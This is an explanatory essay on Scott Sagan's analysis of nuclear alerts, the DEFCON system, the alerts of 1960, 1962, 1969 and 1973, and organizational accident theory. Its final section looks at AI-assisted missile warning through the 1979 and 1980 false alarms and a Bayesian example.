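# Scott Sagan's "Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management" and automated military readiness

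## What did Sagan argue about nuclear alerts?

A nuclear alert is an order that raises the readiness of a country's nuclear forces above its everyday level. Crews report to their bases and stay there. Ground staff fuel and arm the bombers, some aircraft fly to other airfields so that one strike cannot destroy them all, and missile officers take out the keys and codes needed for a launch. Commanders pass coded orders over emergency networks. These steps shorten the time needed to carry out a decision to fire.

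In "Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management", published in *International Security* in spring 1985 (volume 9, number 4, pages 99–139), the American political scientist Scott Sagan examined what a government gains and risks when it alerts nuclear forces in a crisis that it hopes to end without war. He argued that an alert can signal resolve, but that it also loosens leaders' control over their forces and makes accidents and unintended escalation more likely. The same trade-off arises whenever software supplies the warning or recommends the level of readiness.

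### The DEFCON scale

The United States grades its alerts on a scale of five defense readiness conditions, or DEFCONs, from DEFCON 5 in peacetime to DEFCON 1 when war is imminent. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, the Pentagon devised the scale in 1959 so that it could raise alert levels in a systematic, coordinated way. Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3* reports that communication problems during a joint air-defense exercise called Top Hand prompted the United States and Canada to agree on the five levels. Washington can raise the level for one region or one branch of the forces, and commanders have sometimes raised it for single units. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, spent much of the Cold War at DEFCON 4.

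When the DEFCON level changes, each command opens the plans it wrote earlier for the new level. Those plans, not the DEFCON number, specify actions such as loading a bomb or closing a door. They are organizational routines, procedures that a unit carries out when a given order arrives, and they differ from one unit to the next. The National Security Archive's *How Strategic Air Command Would Go to Nuclear War* (2019) presents a declassified example, a SAC wing's 1964 checklist of actions for each level.

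Such a list required different work at different posts. In an underground control center for Minuteman missiles, two officers who received the order for DEFCON 3 verified it with the other centers in their squadron and made sure the blast doors were closed. Each then opened a safe and laid a launch key and an authentication card on the console, where they stayed through every change of shift until the alert ended. Bruce Blair, who did this as a young officer and later wrote about accidental nuclear war, told Smithsonian magazine that the routine guarded against an officer forgetting the combination to the safe, and that it "puts you in the right frame of mind." At a bomber base, DEFCON 3 meant more loaded aircraft, each surrounded by guards and with the war orders already on board.

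Because the actions are bundled, a leader who wants one of them gets the rest too. On September 11, 2001, the authorities wanted to secure the perimeters of U.S. military bases quickly. They knew that a worldwide DEFCON 3 was poorly suited to an attack by hijacked airliners, but by Blair's account it was the fastest means they had. The order also shut the blast doors at the air-defense headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, triggered routines that restricted the movements of the president and vice president, and put bomber and missile bases on short-notice alert.

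### Why leaders order alerts anyway

Alerts are dangerous, but avoiding them can be dangerous too, as John Steinbruner, a specialist in nuclear command at the Brookings Institution, explained in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems* (1986). Nuclear organizations have two conflicting aims. Negative control means that nobody uses a weapon without authority, and positive control means that forces receive and carry out authorized orders. In peacetime negative control comes first, and the procedures for it had worked for more than twenty years. But a government that kept those procedures unchanged deep into a crisis would be vulnerable to defeat by a strike on its leaders and headquarters. Steinbruner estimated that either superpower could disable the other's command system with between 1 and 5 percent of its arsenal, and thought that 1 percent was probably enough.

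Forces at low readiness may be vulnerable, and an alert shifts the balance toward positive control. An alert also sends a message, and leaders who don't order one risk looking irresolute. The Air Force historian Jerome Martin told Smithsonian magazine that a 1976 alert in Korea did what people normally expect of an alert, readying the forces that might have to fight and showing that the United States might act.

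American presidents found this attractive. The National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021) describes an "almost reflexive reliance on displays of military force" in the 1950s and early 1960s. Worldwide DEFCON increases were much rarer. When Sagan's article appeared, there had been three, in May 1960, October 1962 and October 1973, which is little evidence for predicting how a worse crisis would go.

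The other half of the dilemma follows from Steinbruner's two aims, because much of what makes weapons easier to fire on command also makes them easier to fire by mistake. The opponent cannot tell whether an alert is meant to deter an attack or to prepare one.

### From the order to the loss of control

Presidents and their advisers choose a level of alert, but they cannot know everything that thousands of units will then do. Steinbruner argued that operating procedures are too complex, too widely dispersed, and too dependent on each weapons commander's circumstances for anyone to direct them from the center, so he did not blame particular people. The officials who ordered the 1973 alert believed they could keep it from the public, which he thought showed how little they knew about what they were ordering. Scholars of crisis decision-making cited Sagan's article on a closely related point,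 how information gets lost inside bureaucracies.

Commanders then fill in what the order leaves open. They may take extra measures for readiness and defense, within limits, and do not always choose the ones the president would. Sagan returned to this problem with the historian Jeremi Suri in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003), a study of a secret alert in October 1969. Officers and officials fought some presidential orders, ignored or manipulated others, and carried out still others with extra vigor where this suited their own organizations. Even a perfectly informed president would have had to deal with commanders who wanted something else. This evidence comes from a later study of a different crisis, so it supports Sagan's general thesis of 1985 but was not part of his original case for it.

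As more weapons move, the margin for error shrinks. Ed MacNeil, who piloted an FB-111A bomber during the 1973 alert, described how this happens. To protect secrets, the rules forbade anyone to hold the folder of war orders without another officer present. His aircraft had a crew of two, so until the bomber was formally on alert, neither man could sleep or go to the bathroom alone. As a result, they had slept less than two hours in the previous thirty-six. If the crisis had worsened, the exhausted crew might well have had to fly the bomber to another airfield, in bad weather and with the aircraft heavier than MacNeil had ever flown it.

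An alert can also put forces under rules of engagement that political leaders have not thought through. These rules are standing instructions on when forces may use their weapons. Steinbruner's example is the Navy's pursuit of Soviet submarines in 1962. The Navy followed its own rules, and the committee managing the crisis for President Kennedy did not know about the pursuit in advance.

The opponent then reacts to the alert. Each superpower watched the other's forces through sensors that provided far more information than diplomats could, and Steinbruner expected the resulting impressions to crowd out diplomacy. The two sides also had different normal levels of readiness. According to a summary of political scientist Stephen Meyer's work in The New York Review of Books, in the mid-1980s no Soviet strategic bombers were on day-to-day alert and only a small fraction of Soviet submarine missiles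 were available at any moment. If Soviet leaders had merely matched normal American readiness, they would therefore have appeared to be making a dramatic move.

Ending an alert also has dangers. Crews must unload weapons and fly aircraft home, often when they are tired. The side that stands down first is temporarily more exposed than it was at the height of the crisis, so each side has a reason to wait.

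This sequence carries three dangers that call for different remedies. An accident is a failure of equipment or of a tired crew, such as a crash with bombs aboard. Unauthorized action means someone uses a weapon, or takes some lesser step, without the authority to do so. In inadvertent escalation, the equipment works and everyone follows orders, but the opponent interprets the result as preparation for attack. In a study with the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, cited by the same reviewer, Daniel Frei put the chance of an unauthorized nuclear war at "practically zero" but warned that nuclear war could begin through misjudgment and misunderstanding. If he is right, better locks on weapons would address the least likely of the three dangers.

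Steinbruner also supplied the best evidence for the other side. None of the lapses he listed from 1962 and 1973 did serious harm, and he acknowledged that some may have helped settle the crises. He attributed this partly to luck. He may be right, but a handful of crises that ended well is too few to tell how much luck contributed.

### Bracken, Lebow and the lesson of 1914

Paul Bracken made a related argument two years before Sagan in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983). According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Bracken thought the greatest change in nuclear forces over the previous twenty years was a shift from loose to tight coupling between warning and response. Alarming news on one side would produce a reaction almost at once, the other side's sensors would detect that reaction, and the two systems could push each other to higher levels of alert in a "mutually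 reinforcing alert." Bracken doubted that anyone could easily limit such an alert once it began.

Sagan's precedent was the summer of 1914, when Russia considered mobilizing against Austria alone, which might have kept Germany out of the conflict. The general in charge of mobilization objected that a partial call-up would provide too few troops and would wreck the plan for a full one, and the Czar gave way. The railroad timetables did not allow for the partial mobilization that diplomacy required. William Odom, a general on President Carter's National Security Council staff, saw the same problem in American war planning: "you tend to do the things you are organized to do."

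Sagan's thesis concerns the dangers of alerts that leaders choose to order, whereas Bracken was more concerned with how two warning systems might affect each other with little choice on anyone's part. In a chapter for the Harvard volume *Hawks, Doves, and Owls*, however, Bracken called it all but inconceivable that a failed computer chip or a deranged officer could start a war. He worried more that ships would be sunk because someone hastily misread events at sea. The journalist Daniel Ford thought Bracken too trusting. Ford reported that the computers handling American warning data dated from the 1960s and that their designers had planned for an attack of about fifty warheads.

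Lebow (1988), in *Nuclear Crisis Management*, also examined the outbreak of war in 1914 and identified three causes: preemption (striking first because the enemy seems about to), loss of control, and miscalculated escalation. He judged all three equally serious threats in the nuclear age. An alert can contribute to each, because it can look like preparation for a first strike, strain the chain of command, and provoke a larger response than the leaders who ordered it expected. Lebow gave more weight than Bracken to leaders' psychology and how stress affects it. In his subtitle, he called crisis management *A Dangerous Illusion*.

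These writers disagreed less about remedies. Steinbruner wanted governments to concentrate on preventing severe crises, because he did not expect anyone to manage one safely. Bracken also put prevention first, and he wanted a permanent channel between Washington and Moscow and an agreement on "rules of the road" for tense periods. Richard Betts, writing in the same Harvard volume, wanted both governments "thoroughly educated in the dynamics of military alerts." Betts's proposal is the easiest to carry out and addresses the ignorance that starts the trouble, but it does nothing about commanders who understand an order and resist it.

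### *The Limits of Safety*

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan broadened his question from how alerts affect political control to whether any organization can run something as dangerous as a nuclear arsenal without a catastrophic accident. Scholars of organizations had two answers to this broader question.

The pessimistic view came from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* was published in 1984. Perrow argued that a system with two properties will sometimes fail badly, however careful its staff are. The first property is complexity, meaning that parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see. The second is tight coupling, meaning that each step follows the last so quickly or rigidly that nobody has time to intervene. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, though they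 may be very rare.

High reliability theory is more hopeful. Researchers in this school studied organizations that handle dangerous technology with few serious failures, and they concluded that good organization can make up for human weakness. In their view, leaders must put safety first, provide backups for critical parts, train people constantly and learn from mistakes. Clarke (1993) discusses this school and nuclear weapons accidents in *Drs. Pangloss and strangelove meet organizational theory*, and refers to Karl Weick's work on culture as a source of reliability and his study with Karlene Roberts of aircraft carrier flight decks.

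The two schools disagree most sharply about backups. The more hopeful school holds that a second safeguard catches what the first one misses. Perrow replied that every safeguard is also another part, which can interact with the rest in ways nobody planned. Sagan devoted a chapter to such a case. SAC kept a bomber in the air near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that if the radar went silent the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 a bomber on this mission caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar, the backup itself could have produced what looked like the first sign of an attack.

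Sagan concluded that the history of American nuclear operations fits Perrow's theory better, although the absence of any accidental nuclear war seems at first to support the rival theory. He also gave more weight than Perrow had to the organizations' own interests. Units that expect blame for a near miss have a reason to hide it or describe it as a success, and then nobody learns from it. Alerts increase both of the properties that Perrow thought dangerous, because they set more parts moving at once and leave less time to correct an error.

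A Hudson Institute paper on nuclear posture discusses what Sagan called "the catch 22 of close calls." Every false alarm caught in time can count as proof that the safeguards work or as proof that they nearly failed. Settling the matter requires a close look at each incident, rather than a longer list of them, to find out whether the error stopped where the designers intended or somewhere else by chance.

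## What happened when the United States raised its alert level?

### May 1960

In May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. A summit opened in Paris two weeks later but collapsed when Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev walked out in protest. American officials worried that the Soviet Union might act against the United States or its European allies. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates, who was in Paris, raised the alert level from DEFCON 4 to DEFCON 3, according to the Arms Control Association. The National Security Archive identifies this as the first use of the scale.

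Gates defended the order before a Senate committee on June 2. According to The Press's *Russia Will Not Risk War* (1960), he had sent it on May 15, after learning that Khrushchev intended to wreck the conference, and he called it "prudent" and "absolutely essential." He also disclosed that a second, similar alert had begun the night before and would last several days.

Gates wanted the alert as a precaution and did not present it to the senators as a message to Moscow. He told them that Soviet leaders knew American defenses well and understood that firing on an allied base would be suicide. No attack came, but if he was right, none would have come without the alert either. He explained why he gave the order, but not how he worded it or what each command did on receiving it. The episode is therefore poor evidence on whether the forces did what he intended, though it does show how readily one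 cabinet member could raise readiness around the world during a diplomatic quarrel.

### October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is much better documented. On October 22, 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade to force the Soviet Union to remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba. Most American forces went to DEFCON 3. Two days later SAC went to DEFCON 2, one step short of war, and stayed there until November 15. About 65 of its bombers were in the air at any time. The Soviet Union also raised its nuclear alert level, though not as high.

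Kennedy wanted the Soviet missiles out of Cuba without a war, and he and his advisers tried to supervise the military closely. In *The Limits of Safety*, published eight years after the article, Sagan used archival research to show how much the military did without their knowledge. For example, an Atlas intercontinental missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was ready for a scheduled test when DEFCON 3 took effect. Crews put nuclear warheads on the missiles around it but left this one set up for its test. At four in the morning on October 26, the base launched it over the Pacific without any further order from Washington. The leaders watching the missiles in Cuba did not know about the launch.

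Michael Krepon retold the episode in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), but could not say whether the base commander had failed to connect the test with the crisis or had wanted to send the Kremlin a message. He noted that Moscow fortunately had no early-warning satellite in orbit at the time. A failure to connect the two is the more troubling explanation for Sagan's purposes, because it requires no disobedience. The base had permission for the test and the alert order did not cancel it, so the launch went ahead in circumstances that nobody had considered when approving it.

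*The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein, 2025) summarizes Sagan's account of a false alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin. On October 25, a sentry at an air base near Duluth, Minnesota, saw a bear climbing the fence, mistook it for an intruder, shot at it and sounded the sabotage alarm. Guards rushed out at airfields across the region. At Volk Field, the wrong bell rang, the one reserved for the outbreak of nuclear war. Crews were already rolling their aircraft toward takeoff when an officer drove in front of them and made them stop.

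Three days later, radar operators in Moorestown, New Jersey, told the national command post that a missile from Cuba was about to explode near Tampa, Florida. Someone had loaded a test tape simulating such a launch just as a real satellite came over the horizon. The operators had no notice of the satellite because the facility that normally supplied it had been switched to watching for Soviet missile launches, a change that was meant to improve warning but removed a safeguard against false alarms.

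Meanwhile, a U-2 collecting samples from Soviet nuclear tests strayed over Siberia, and Soviet fighters almost intercepted it. Katzenstein quotes Sagan as concluding that Kennedy may have been prudent but did not have "unchallenged final control over U.S. nuclear weapons."

American leaders were also wrong about the forces facing them. At a conference in Havana in 1992, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, learned that Cuba had held about 40,000 Soviet troops, not the 10,000 he had assumed. He also learned that it had held short-range nuclear weapons, which the local commander controlled for several days. Steinbruner had used the Navy's pursuit of Soviet submarines as an example of unexamined rules of engagement. The pursuit was more dangerous than he could have known, because one of the submarines carried a nuclear torpedo. Three of its officers voted on whether to fire it, and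 Vasili Arkhipov voted no.

### What close calls prove

None of these incidents led to war, as a defender of alerts can reasonably point out. The officer at Volk Field stopped the aircraft, no bomb exploded at Tampa, and Kennedy and Khrushchev settled the crisis on October 28. Sagan's reply is the "catch 22 of close calls" from the Hudson Institute paper, which is that each incident can be read as evidence that alerts are safe or that they are dangerous.

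A bomber accident outside any crisis can be read as evidence for or against Perrow's view. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. By Katzenstein's account, three safety mechanisms on one of them failed and a fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented a nuclear explosion. This seems to show that backups work, but the same type of switch failed more than twenty times in the next twenty years. Sagan met this ambiguity throughout his research, and he came to favor Perrow's view because of how actively the organizations resisted learning from their mistakes.

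Simple arithmetic supports Sagan's point that the absence of a nuclear war is weak evidence that alerts are safe. If each of the four alerts had carried a one-in-ten chance of nuclear war, there would still have been about a two-in-three chance of getting through all four without one. The longer record is not much more reassuring. Katzenstein cites the forecaster Nate Silver's estimate that a large nuclear war has about a 0.35 percent chance of happening each year. At that rate, there would be roughly a three-in-four chance of eighty years without one.

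The four quiet outcomes are equally weak evidence that the alerts nearly ended in disaster, since they also fit a risk of one in a thousand. The argument has to rest on the incidents themselves, which differ in how many further errors a war would have required. If the Volk Field aircraft had taken off, several more people would have had to make mistakes before anyone attacked the Soviet Union. The officers on Arkhipov's submarine were one vote away from using a nuclear weapon. The 1962 evidence firmly establishes that leaders did not control their forces in the way they supposed, but how close this brought the world to war is much less certain.

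### October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973. By the third week Israel was winning and threatened to trap Egypt's Third Army, about 20,000 soldiers, on the east bank of the Suez Canal. Henry Kissinger, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser to President Nixon, negotiated a cease-fire in Moscow, and the UN Security Council adopted it on October 22. The fighting continued, partly because Kissinger had secretly allowed the Israelis to breach the agreement he had just made, according to declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Kissinger Gave Green Light for Israeli Offensive Violating 1973 Cease-Fire* (2003).

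At 9:35 p.m. on October 24 the Soviet ambassador read Kissinger a letter from Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. Brezhnev proposed that American and Soviet troops enforce the cease-fire together. He wrote that if the United States refused, the Soviet Union would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally." According to the U.S. Department of Defense's official history, *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, Kissinger and Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, decided not to wake Nixon, whom they thought too distraught over Watergate to take part. At about 10:40 p.m. seven officials, none of them elected, met in the White House Situation Room.

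The group had grounds for alarm, because seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert and the Soviet airlift of supplies to the Arab states had suddenly stopped, which might mean that the planes were about to carry troops. The group also suspected that Moscow was taking advantage of Nixon's weakness. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, later described the intended message as "We are quite capable of reacting; don't you dare do anything."

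At 11:41 p.m. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ordered American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3. SAC readied more than a thousand aircraft, and commanders canceled leave and training. The group feared that the Soviets might not notice in time, so it also sent two aircraft carriers to join a third in the Mediterranean, recalled 75 B-52 bombers from Guam and alerted the 82nd Airborne Division. According to the National Security Archive, 99.5 percent of American intercontinental missiles were on high alert, though most of them were close to launch readiness on an ordinary day.

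Kissinger wanted Moscow to see all this without the American public noticing. Moorer told him that the forces could do it discreetly. Schlesinger recalled looking at Moorer "in amazement," because the air defense forces were largely reservists, whose families would be getting telephone calls. Steinbruner took the hope of secrecy as proof that officials did not understand their own order, but Schlesinger's recollection suggests that at least one of them did. Kissinger heard the details on the radio the next morning. The United States had consulted only Britain beforehand, and the other NATO allies were furious. Burr (2009), an analyst at the National Security Archive, found that the Air Force was still refusing to release any reference to the DEFCON 3 alert, although The New York Times had explained the term in 1973.

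Sagan's thesis is about leaders losing control of the forces below them, but in 1973 the president also lacked control over the decision to raise the alert level. Nixon told reporters on October 26 that he had ordered the alert himself "shortly after midnight," by which time Moorer had already sent the order. Schlesinger remembered Haig occasionally leaving the meeting and returning with the president's decisions. According to the U.S. Department of Defense history, this was either a ruse by Haig or a faulty memory, and Nixon learned of the alert the next morning and then approved it.

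#### The radiation reading

A Soviet freighter may also have contributed to the decision. *The United States' Nuclear and Non-Nuclear Weapons Are Dangerously Entangled* (Acton and Blanchette, Foreign Policy, 2019) describes how an unreliable detector picked up what seemed to be radiation from the ship, which was bound for Egypt. American officials concluded that the Soviet Union was sending nuclear warheads there, but Acton and Blanchette think this conclusion was almost certainly wrong.

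It is uncertain how much the reading mattered. In 2016, when the CIA released its briefings for Nixon, the news agency JTA reported that intelligence about a weapons shipment had caused the alert. Acton and Blanchette say only that Washington acted "partly in response" to the reading. In the Pentagon's account of the meeting, the officials discuss Brezhnev's letter, the airborne divisions, the airlift and the ships that might equip Soviet troops, but not warheads. The letter and the troop movements were probably enough to produce the alert on their own, though a false reading could still have made the other signs look worse.

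#### Did the signal work?

Kissinger told Schlesinger the next day that he thought the alert had succeeded. No Soviet troops arrived, and the Security Council adopted a new cease-fire resolution. If the alert prevented a superpower clash in the Middle East, the risk was arguably worth taking.

Later evidence from the Soviet side undermines this defense. According to the U.S. Department of Defense history, Brezhnev himself had added the threat of unilateral action as a bluff, to push Washington into enforcing the cease-fire jointly. Moscow had no serious contingency plans for intervening. If so, the Soviets were not preparing an operation for the alert to deter.

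The message also did not reach the Soviets as its senders intended. Soviet forces detected the alert at once, despite worries that they might miss it, but the American reply to Brezhnev was not due to go out until 5:40 a.m., six hours after Moorer's order. Kremlin leaders barely understood Watergate and had not been planning around Nixon's weakness. Brezhnev guessed that domestic trouble had strained Nixon's nerves. When colleagues urged him to mobilize, he refused, saying, "Let him cool down and explain the nuclear alert first."

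Acton and Blanchette add that the Soviet Union reportedly issued a preliminary order to begin alerting its own nuclear forces. This is hard to reconcile with a decision to ignore the American alert, unless the military took a first step and Brezhnev then declined to go further. Either way, the restraint came from Brezhnev overruling some of his colleagues, and officials in Washington could not have known that he would.

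Their decision was still not foolish given the evidence they had. They could not know what Brezhnev intended, and a Soviet landing would have been very dangerous. But the signal's success cannot justify the risk, because the Soviets were probably not going to invade anyway.

### October 1969

The documents on another worldwide alert, in October 1969, were still secret when Sagan wrote in 1985. They are a useful check on his argument because he did not build it around this case. For about two weeks, Nixon had the Pentagon raise the readiness of nuclear forces under the name "Joint Chiefs of Staff Readiness Test." SAC put bombers on higher alert and finally flew them, armed with nuclear weapons, over northern Alaska for 18 hours at a stretch. Navy ships made unusual maneuvers and shadowed Soviet merchant vessels bound for North Vietnam. According to the Arms Control Association, the operation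 was meant to jar Moscow without alarming it.

That effect was delicate, and it depended on thousands of people who did not know its purpose. Because officers and officials obeyed selectively, Sagan and Suri concluded in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* that the alert was only "loosely coupled" to Nixon's orders. Its details reflected the commanders' operational interests and the aims of lower-level officials as much as his strategy.

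They accepted the usual explanation, that Nixon wanted to look reckless enough to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam for a settlement. But according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*, State Department historians with full access to the classified record found "no definitive explanation" and set out a rival theory, that Nixon hoped to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China. Intelligence reports from the time indicated that Soviet leaders were considering an attack on Chinese nuclear facilities, and Kissinger later wrote that the United States had "raised our profile somewhat" over such threats.

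General Earle Wheeler, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote to the defense secretary on November 6 that he could not measure the operation's success because its objectives were unknown. He suggested that the two of them and the senior commanders should be told the objectives next time.

His complaint is evidence that disobedience explains only part of the gap between what Nixon wanted and what the military did. Some officers pursued their own interests, but Nixon's secrecy must also have contributed, because even a disciplined commander cannot adapt a maneuver to a purpose he has never been told.

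*The Madman Nuclear Alert* concludes that the operation was both ineffective and dangerous, "the worst of all worlds." It was dangerous whatever Nixon was trying to do, but the uncertainty about his aim also makes it harder to judge whether it was ineffective. If he was thinking of Vietnam, the case that it failed is strong, since Moscow did nothing to help him there. If he was thinking of China, the feared strike did not happen, though nobody has shown that the alert had anything to do with it. The CIA reported on October 27 that it saw no sign of acute Soviet concern.

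### Do alerts still work as signals?

The best theoretical case for alerts comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance." A government can take a step that raises the danger of a war neither side wants, without threatening to choose war, and let the other side decide whether to go on sharing that danger. Katzenstein explains that the uncertainty has to come from something the threatening government does not fully control.

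On this view, the accidents and loose control that Sagan criticizes are part of what makes an alert persuasive, because an alert persuades by being risky. A perfectly safe alert would be a weak signal. Schelling still thought the danger was manageable, since both sides would grow more careful as they got closer to war, and wars began through decisions, not accidents. Sagan's evidence from 1962 challenges that belief, because a leader who does not know that a missile is about to be launched from Vandenberg cannot judge how much risk he is running, let alone adjust it.

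The four alerts partly support Schelling. In 1962 both leaders came to fear an accidental war, and that fear helped push them toward a settlement. But one cannot separate the effect of DEFCON 2 from that of the blockade, the troops gathering in Florida and Kennedy's private promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Moscow noticed the 1973 alert but misread it. The 1969 maneuvers took place without a visible crisis to explain them, and Moscow may have found them pointless or not credible.

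William Burr and Jeffrey Kimball, writing for the Arms Control Association in 2022, argued that such signals lost much of their force once the Soviet Union could retaliate on a large scale. In the 1950s an American threat carried little risk of destruction at home. By the later 1960s that risk was no longer small, and both superpowers became more reluctant to make such threats. Kimball has long held that nuclear threats do not advance American policy, so his reading is not neutral, but it fits how rare worldwide alerts became after 1962.

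Russia revived the practice in 2022. Within days of invading Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face unprecedented consequences, then put Russian strategic forces on "special combat readiness." He announced this publicly, but it was unclear what his forces had done. This was nearly the reverse of Nixon's method in 1969, when forces moved without explanation. Burr and Kimball, writing that April, still discussed a higher Russian alert level as a possibility. They thought nuclear threats had low credibility between states that could destroy each other, but they would not dismiss this one, given the violence of the war.

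So alerts can still get a government's attention, but making them convey a particular meaning is much harder. Acton and Blanchette expect the problem to grow because nuclear-armed states increasingly rely on missiles and aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. An opponent who sees them move during a crisis may not be able to tell which kind is on board. Acton and Blanchette do think an exact repeat of the freighter episode is unlikely, because the United States has become far better at detecting warheads since 1973.

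## What changes when AI supplies the warning or sets readiness?

Political leaders or their advisers ordered the four worldwide alerts. Other alerts start lower in the chain of command, when officers at a warning center or a bomber command act on what their screens show. The early warning system consists of the sensors, computers and people that detect and assess a possible attack. An error in this system can set off many of the routines Sagan worried about before any elected leader hears of it.

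### What is automated now

American warning systems already use semi-automated tools to detect and track possible launches, and human operators then interpret the results, according to Agahi (2026) in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. Albon (2026) reported in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the Space Force has retired the last two satellites of a warning network from the 1970s and is preparing to field a new one.

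Companies are now adding AI to parts of the system. Agahi notes that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. In 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked for more ambitious software. Its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* invites companies to build a tool that combines radar, satellite imagery, video and classified intelligence reports. The tool must display new data within five seconds, and preferably two, and attach a confidence score to each alert. Alerts may go to a human analyst or straight into an automated workflow. The project concerns space and missile threats in general, not nuclear readiness.

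Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems link warning, leaders and nuclear forces. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired general Shanahan (2025) saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Nine months later, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) reported that the Pentagon was using AI in NC3 cybersecurity, although nuclear uses were a lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. An automated alert posture, in which software recommends or makes changes in readiness when set conditions are met, is speculative for now and would go well beyond any of these projects.

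### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Simpler computers have already caused alerts by mistake. On November 9, 1979, American warning systems reported an imminent nuclear attack. In *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert and an emergency command aircraft took off. By the usual account, data simulating a Soviet attack had entered the live system, and officers ended the alarm after checking the sensors directly and finding no launches. Kimball gives a similar cause for the alarm of June 3, 1980, but the declassified record points to a different fault.

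*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) uses that record to reconstruct the events minute by minute. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which receives data from all the warning sensors, constantly sent the other command centers a message giving the number of incoming missiles, as a check that the circuits worked. A faulty 47-cent chip began inserting the digit 2 into these messages at random.

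At 2:25 a.m. on June 3, a display at SAC showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. At 2:27 the SAC duty controller, who could act at his own discretion, sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD reported a minute later that no sensor had detected anything. SAC's display cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard. Then false numbers appeared again: 2,020 land-based missiles at SAC, 200 submarine missiles at the Pentagon, and later 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.

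By then every command post was convinced that the data were wrong, according to a Senate report that Podvig used. At 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless called a Threat Assessment Conference, which brings in more senior officers and triggers protective measures. Two minutes later the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The national emergency command aircraft had also taxied into position, but a watch officer held it on the ground. SAC ended its alert at 2:58, after 33 minutes.

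NORAD then put its computers back into their June 3 configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault. On June 6 false missiles appeared on displays again, and SAC again sent its crews to start engines. The Pentagon's conference ended within four minutes of the first false display, but SAC waited another thirteen minutes before standing down. NORAD finally switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

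It is hard to say how close this came to a launch. By Kimball's account, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, recalled being one minute away from calling Carter to recommend retaliation. But nobody convened the Missile Attack Conference, which brings in the president, and almost from the start NORAD had said there was no attack. The Senate investigators defended SAC's decision to send out its crews, and Podvig agrees that it was arguably reversible. He finds the decision harder to excuse the second time, when everyone knew the system was producing errors.

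In both June alarms, people had the correct information early, but the routines continued anyway. Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve an action before a system carries it out, guarantees very little. Operators gave great weight to a display of random numbers even though their own sensor data contradicted it. He asks what they would have done with a polished AI assessment whose reasoning NORAD could not explain.

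### Two signs out of three

The June alarms came when nobody had a particular reason to expect an attack. Bruce Blair, the former missile officer, was concerned about the same kind of error during a crisis. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement to Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, quote his account in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* of how NORAD judged warnings during the Cold War. NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, which is the general assessment of whether an enemy is likely to attack. Positive signs from any two of the three justified a high-confidence report.

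On an ordinary day this meant that both a satellite and a radar had to indicate an attack. In a crisis, strategic intelligence counted as one positive sign, so one sensor was enough. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable its sensors, so during a nuclear crisis it was prepared to count an unexplained outage as a sign of attack. Taken literally, those rules could have produced a high-confidence warning from political tension and a broken radar, even if no sensor had detected a missile.

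The rule has a sensible basis. An attack really is more likely in a crisis, so the same alarm deserves more belief. Barrett and colleagues compare strategic intelligence to a Bayesian prior, the probability someone assigns to an event before new evidence arrives. If *p* is the prior probability of attack, *d* the chance that the system detects a real one, and *f* the chance of an alarm when there is none, then:

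P(attack, given an alarm) = *dp* / [*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Let *d* be 0.99.

| Situation | Prior chance of attack | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1% |
| Crisis, sensors as reliable as in peacetime | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 91% |
| Crisis, unusual activity confuses the sensors | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 50% |

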